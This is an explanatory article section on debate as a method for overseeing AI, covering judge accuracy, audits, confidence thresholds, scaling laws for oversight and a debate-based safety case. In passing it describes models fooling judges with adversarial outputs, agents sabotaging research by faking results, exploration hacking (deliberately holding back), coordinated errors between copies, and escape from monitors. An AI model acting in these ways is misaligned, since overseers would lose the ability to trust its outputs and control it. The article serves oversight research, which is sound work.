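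The DeepMind team suggests using a more powerful judge that takes no part in the training as a substitute for true answers. But a model can learn to fool that judge too. Wang cites an experiment by Yixin Liu and colleagues (2026) in which models trained with reasoning judges impressed a stronger judge, partly by writing adversarial outputs. One of them, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, scored 89.6 percent on a creative-writing test, slightly above the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2 percent. The training would have seemed successful to anyone who looked only at the scores.

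A developer can get some protection by setting aside questions with known answers and running debates on them throughout training. A drop in the judge's MCC on those questions would be a good reason to stop training. A steady score would be less informative, because bluffs are likely to be easiest to expose on questions with known answers.

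## When to accept, withhold or escalate a verdict

Training averages over thousands of verdicts, so it can still work when many of them are wrong. Someone who acts on a single verdict can't rely on averaging, and needs to know how often verdicts of that kind are wrong.

The accuracy they need depends on the cost of a mistake. If acting on a right verdict gains G and acting on a wrong one loses L, then acting is better than doing nothing when the probability p that the verdict is right satisfies

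p > L / (L + G).

Suppose a firm saves £1,000 by skipping an inspection when a part is sound, and loses £9,000 when it isn't. The firm should skip the inspection only if the verdict "this part is sound" has more than a 90 percent chance of being right. If the loss were £3,000, the threshold would be 75 percent.

### Keeping only confident verdicts

An overseer can raise accuracy by setting aside verdicts the judge is unsure about. Carro and colleagues tested this on people who had judged debates alone or before a group discussion and had rated their confidence from 0 to 100.

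| Verdicts kept | Right |
|---|---|
| All | 61.3% |
| Confidence of at least 75 | 74.0% |
| Confidence of at least 85 | 75.0% |

At the higher threshold, 27.6 percent of the verdicts remained. Out of 100 verdicts, an overseer would keep about 28, of which 7 would be wrong, and withhold 72, of which about 40 would be right and 32 wrong. A withheld verdict is therefore still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Raising the threshold from 75 to 85 added only one point of accuracy.

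The filter clearly helps, but 75 percent is too low for the firm with £9,000 at risk. Judging by the group sizes in the experiment, only about 60 to 90 verdicts passed the higher threshold, so the figure is also uncertain by roughly 10 points either way.

Filtering by confidence improved accuracy less in an earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues (2023). Judges were right in 84 percent of debates between people, and in 88 percent of those where they were at least 95 percent confident. Differences between judges were larger. Every judge in the better half was right at least 90 percent of the time, so choosing judges by their record may improve accuracy more than filtering by confidence. Picking the best judges after seeing their results exaggerates that benefit, so an overseer would have to test them again on new questions.

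A confidence threshold also works only for the procedure it was set for. In the COVID-19 experiment reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, confidence among mainstream judges who began and ended with the wrong answer rose by 20.0 percent after consultancy and 9.9 percent after debate. Since group discussion also raises confidence without improving accuracy, the overseer should record the judge's confidence right after the debate, before the judge talks to anyone.

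AI judges can be confident even when they are often wrong. In Carro and colleagues' experiment with assigned beliefs, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average confidence of 88 after debates in which its assigned belief was false, although most of its answers there were wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 was nearly always right when its assigned belief was true and nearly always wrong when it was false, but its average confidence was 82 and 80 respectively, so filtering by confidence would hardly separate the two groups. This is an extreme case because the instructions caused many of the errors, but it shows why an AI judge's confidence needs to be tested separately.

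### Auditing the judge

An audit runs the whole procedure on known-answer questions and counts the errors. If the judge gets a share p of n questions right, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

A measured accuracy of 75 percent on 100 questions means the true accuracy is likely between about 66.5 and 83.5 percent. Halving that margin of error takes four times as many questions.

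| Questions | Margin around a measured 75% | Score needed to be fairly sure of at least 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 points | 83% |
| 400 | 4.2 points | 79% |
| 1,600 | 2.1 points | 77% |

The last column matters most to someone with a break-even point. A judge who scores exactly 75 percent in an audit has about an even chance of having a true accuracy below 75 percent.

If the overseer will act only on confident verdicts, only those count towards the audit's sample size, n. With 27.6 percent of verdicts passing the confidence filter, it takes about 360 questions to get 100 usable verdicts and about 1,450 to get 400. Establishing a very low error rate also takes a large audit, because a judge who makes no mistakes on 300 questions could still have a true error rate of up to about 1 percent.

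#### Why an easy audit misleads

The margin of error accounts only for chance in which audit questions were sampled. It applies to the judge's later questions only if they resemble the audit questions, which are usually easier because somebody could answer them.

Suppose a judge is right on 82 percent of easy questions and 54 percent of hard ones. In an audit where three quarters of the questions are easy, the judge will be right 75 percent of the time. If three quarters of the real questions are hard, its accuracy on the real questions will be only 61 percent. A larger audit with the same mix of questions would make the 75 percent estimate more precise, but it would still overstate the judge's accuracy on the real questions by just as much.

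Results can vary just as much between subjects. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, compared people and AI models on 3,957 questions related to AI oversight. When people saw an AI model's three best answers, their accuracy rose by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fell by 26 points on a set of factual questions. Someone who audited only one of these sets would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

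Adjusting confidence scores on a mixed set of questions has the same weakness. When Shi and colleagues did this, the models' confidence matched their accuracy more closely overall, but within individual sets of questions it was still off by an average of 14 to 18 percentage points.

An overseer can reduce the problem by reporting accuracy separately for each subject and level of difficulty, and by withholding verdicts on kinds of questions the audit didn't cover. For questions that nobody can answer, the overseer can only extrapolate, as described earlier.

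### When the debaters outgrow the judge

An audit can also go out of date when a stronger model replaces the debaters. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how quickly oversight fails as the overseen system pulls ahead. They used Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings gives the expected share of wins. An overseer with rating G beats a system with rating H with probability

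1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. An overseer whose rating is 400 points lower wins about 9 percent of the time.

Each model had a general ability rating from a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and separate ratings for how well it played each side of four games. The games were debate, with the overseer as judge; Mafia, where villagers try to identify a hidden killer; a search for malicious code; and a role-play in which an AI system tries to escape from its monitor. The estimates below are for a gap of 400 points in general ability.

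| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Finding malicious code | 10.0% |
| Preventing escape | 9.4% |

Debate scores far higher than the other games only because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while random play almost never wins the others. A verdict from a judge who is right 51.7 percent of the time should shift an undecided person's confidence by less than two percentage points.

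These figures come from curves fitted to the games. They also account for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so if each of three stages had a 90 percent chance, all three would succeed only 73 percent of the time.

A more hopeful result in the same data is that, on most of the question sets, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. Engels and colleagues expected stronger debaters not to win more often, since each also faced a stronger opponent. If the pattern holds, a better judge should help even when the debaters are very persuasive.

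The games are too simple to estimate an error rate for real oversight. The models deceived because they were instructed to, the debaters had no chance to collude, and a popularity vote is a rough measure of ability. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. The safest lesson is to repeat the audit whenever the debaters or the judge change, and to stop using verdicts from a judge whose accuracy has fallen close to 50 percent.

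### Dividing judgements between people and AI

It is natural to ask a person when an AI's verdict is doubtful, and to ask an AI when a person's is. That can work if the two make different mistakes. Shi and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people and took the most common answer from each group of three. The table compares the answers of these groups, who had no AI help, with those of a Claude Sonnet model.

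| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| AI wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% |

People were right on 62.5 percent of the questions and the AI on 65.3 percent. Someone who always knew whether to believe the people or the AI would have been right on 78.0 percent. Pairing an AI model with a second model is less useful than pairing it with people. On the test questions, someone who always chose correctly between Sonnet and Gemini would have been right 74.9 percent of the time, compared with 78 to 79 percent when choosing between either model and people.

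Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing between the two answers, across 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and type of human help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than if they had always used the source that was better on that question set.

Confidence was too weak a guide to whether an answer was right. If one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The figure is 68 percent for Gemini and 64 percent for the level of agreement among the three people.

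The table suggests a more modest use for a second opinion, which is to identify disagreements worth sending to someone better informed. A disagreement is little help in deciding whom to believe, because when exactly one source was right, it was the AI 55 percent of the time. Agreement is only moderately reassuring, because both sources were wrong on 22 percent of the questions. If they had given the same wrong answer on each of those questions, their shared answer would have been right about 69 percent of the time.

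#### Asking before showing the AI's answer

People became a poorer check on the AI once they had its help. In one version, they saw three possible answers from Sonnet, with reasons, and their accuracy on the questions Sonnet got wrong fell from 36.7 percent without help to 20.6 percent with it. When Gemini split the task into parts and filled in most of them, this accuracy fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. With help, people did better on questions the AI got right, so their overall accuracy hardly changed and would not have revealed the problem.

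The participants answered individual questions and did not judge debates, and the comparison between helped and unhelped groups was not randomised. Still, a drop this large is a good reason to collect a person's answer before showing them the AI's verdict. Shi and colleagues suggest this remedy but have not tested it. They also cite earlier work in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they received its evidence without its conclusion.

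### Where to send a doubtful verdict

The right next step depends on why the verdict is doubtful.

| What the overseer finds | Next step |
|---|---|
| The verdict changes with the order of the cases, or depends on a misread statement | Rerun the debate |
| The verdict is stable, but the judge's confidence is below the threshold | Add a different kind of judge |
| The judges disagree, or one technical fact decides the case | Ask an expert |
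| Both answers fail, the dispute is about values, or nobody can check the deciding fact | Record no verdict |

Rerunning a debate and taking the majority verdict can correct random errors. If a judge is right 75 percent of the time and its errors vary randomly from run to run, the majority of three runs is right 84 percent of the time. If the judge makes the same mistake in every run, three runs are no better than one. The overseer should fix the number of runs in advance, because three runs with the first judge have a 58 percent chance of producing at least one wrong verdict, and someone who reruns the debate until they like the result could accept it.

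For a high-stakes decision, the rule can be stricter than a majority. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) proposes accepting an AI-written research paper only if it passes all of n debates. If the debates are independent and each passes a false paper 25 percent of the time, five debates will all pass it about once in 1,000 times. But a sound paper that passes each debate 90 percent of the time will pass all five only 59 percent of the time.

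A second judge is worth adding if it is likely to make different mistakes from the first. This favours pairing a person with an AI model over pairing two AI models.

An expert is most useful when asked a narrow question. In the footbridge dispute described earlier, an engineer could check the 10-tonne limit without reading the debate. Expert time is limited, though, and a confidence threshold of 85 would send the expert 72 out of 100 verdicts. If the expert is right 95 percent of the time, about 4 of those will end up wrong, compared with 7 of the 28 that the overseer accepted directly, so most of the remaining errors would be in cases the expert never saw. The overseer should therefore also send the expert a random sample of the confident verdicts.

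The judge's form must allow for no verdict. Elasky and colleagues had the judge mark each debater's position separately as correct or incorrect, with a confidence from 0.5 to 1. In one published debate about a grid puzzle, the judge marked both positions incorrect with a confidence of 0.95. With this kind of form, the judge can distinguish "both are wrong" from "I can't tell", which would be a confidence near 0.5.

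When a judge withholds a verdict, the record should say why and what evidence would settle the question. The effect of withholding depends on what happens in the meantime. If a program goes live unless a judge objects, withholding a verdict has the same effect as approving the program.

### What a safety argument needs besides accurate verdicts

A developer who wants to use debate to show that a whole AI system is safe needs much more than a good judge. Buhl and colleagues examined what else would be needed and sketched a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting.

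The example in the safety case sketch is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and delivers a research paper, and the company then resets the data centre. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The company has trained the agent through debate, and the safety case depends on four claims.

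| Claim | Main gap |
|---|---|
| Training has made the agent good at debate | Nobody knows how to show that the agent isn't holding back |
| An agent that is good at debate gives mostly correct answers | It requires stable arguments and judges without large consistent errors |
| The agent stays as accurate in use as it was in training | Continued training can ensure this only where single mistakes do little harm |
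| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | Errors may be coordinated |

Accurate verdicts mainly support the second claim. Buhl and colleagues worry about consistent errors by the judge, because they expect random ones to average out over training. Trial debates on questions with known answers could measure consistent errors, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to questions without known answers. They also don't know how low the rate of consistent error would have to be.

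The second claim also needs a form of debate that defeats obfuscated arguments. Prover-estimator debate appeared a month after the safety case sketch, but its proof covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions hold despite small errors. The sketch contains no evidence that the arguments in AI research are stable. Buhl and colleagues point out that this gap may reduce usefulness more than safety, because the procedure should return no answer when an argument is not stable.

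The first claim has less support. An agent might avoid trying certain winning arguments so that training never reinforces them, which is called *exploration hacking*. Its scores would then look as if training had finished. One test is to keep training the critic while the agent stays fixed. If the agent's reward barely drops, it was probably not holding back. Buhl and colleagues list several such ideas but say they don't yet have a reliable method. They think exploration hacking is the main obstacle, but call this view "mostly a hunch". Guan and Hou's small models failed to learn prover-estimator debate, which suggests that ordinary training difficulties could also be an obstacle.

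#### How many errors the setting can bear

To illustrate the fourth claim with numbers, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run and 0.1 percent of its actions are bad, so a run contains one bad action on average. If bad actions occur independently and sabotage takes five of them, about 0.4 percent of runs will contain enough. If sabotage takes only one, 63 percent of runs will.

Assuming independence is optimistic when a system may be trying to cause harm. Over 1,000 runs, the same error rate allows 1,000 bad actions, and an agent could in principle take them all in one run. Resetting the data centre makes coordination harder, but Buhl and colleagues accept that copies of the same system might still coordinate without communicating. A paper could also mislead using only true statements, and a debate about whether it contains false claims might miss this.

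The sketch doesn't cover settings where one mistake could be disastrous. Further training corrects the agent only after it has made a mistake, which would be too late. One proposal is to have the agent suggest many actions and debate them before it carries any out. In a forum version of the paper, UK AISI, the government institute where the four authors worked, says that the overall argument "isn't that strong with current techniques".

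*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises AI researchers because they tend to write safety cases for alignment after development, to justify releasing a system. In industries with long experience of safety cases, engineers use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies only partly to the debate sketch, which begins with the choice of a setting and continues training during use. But the sketch covers only one of the three dangers that Buhl and colleagues identify. The other two, malicious code leaving the data centre and the agent itself escaping, would each need a separate argument.
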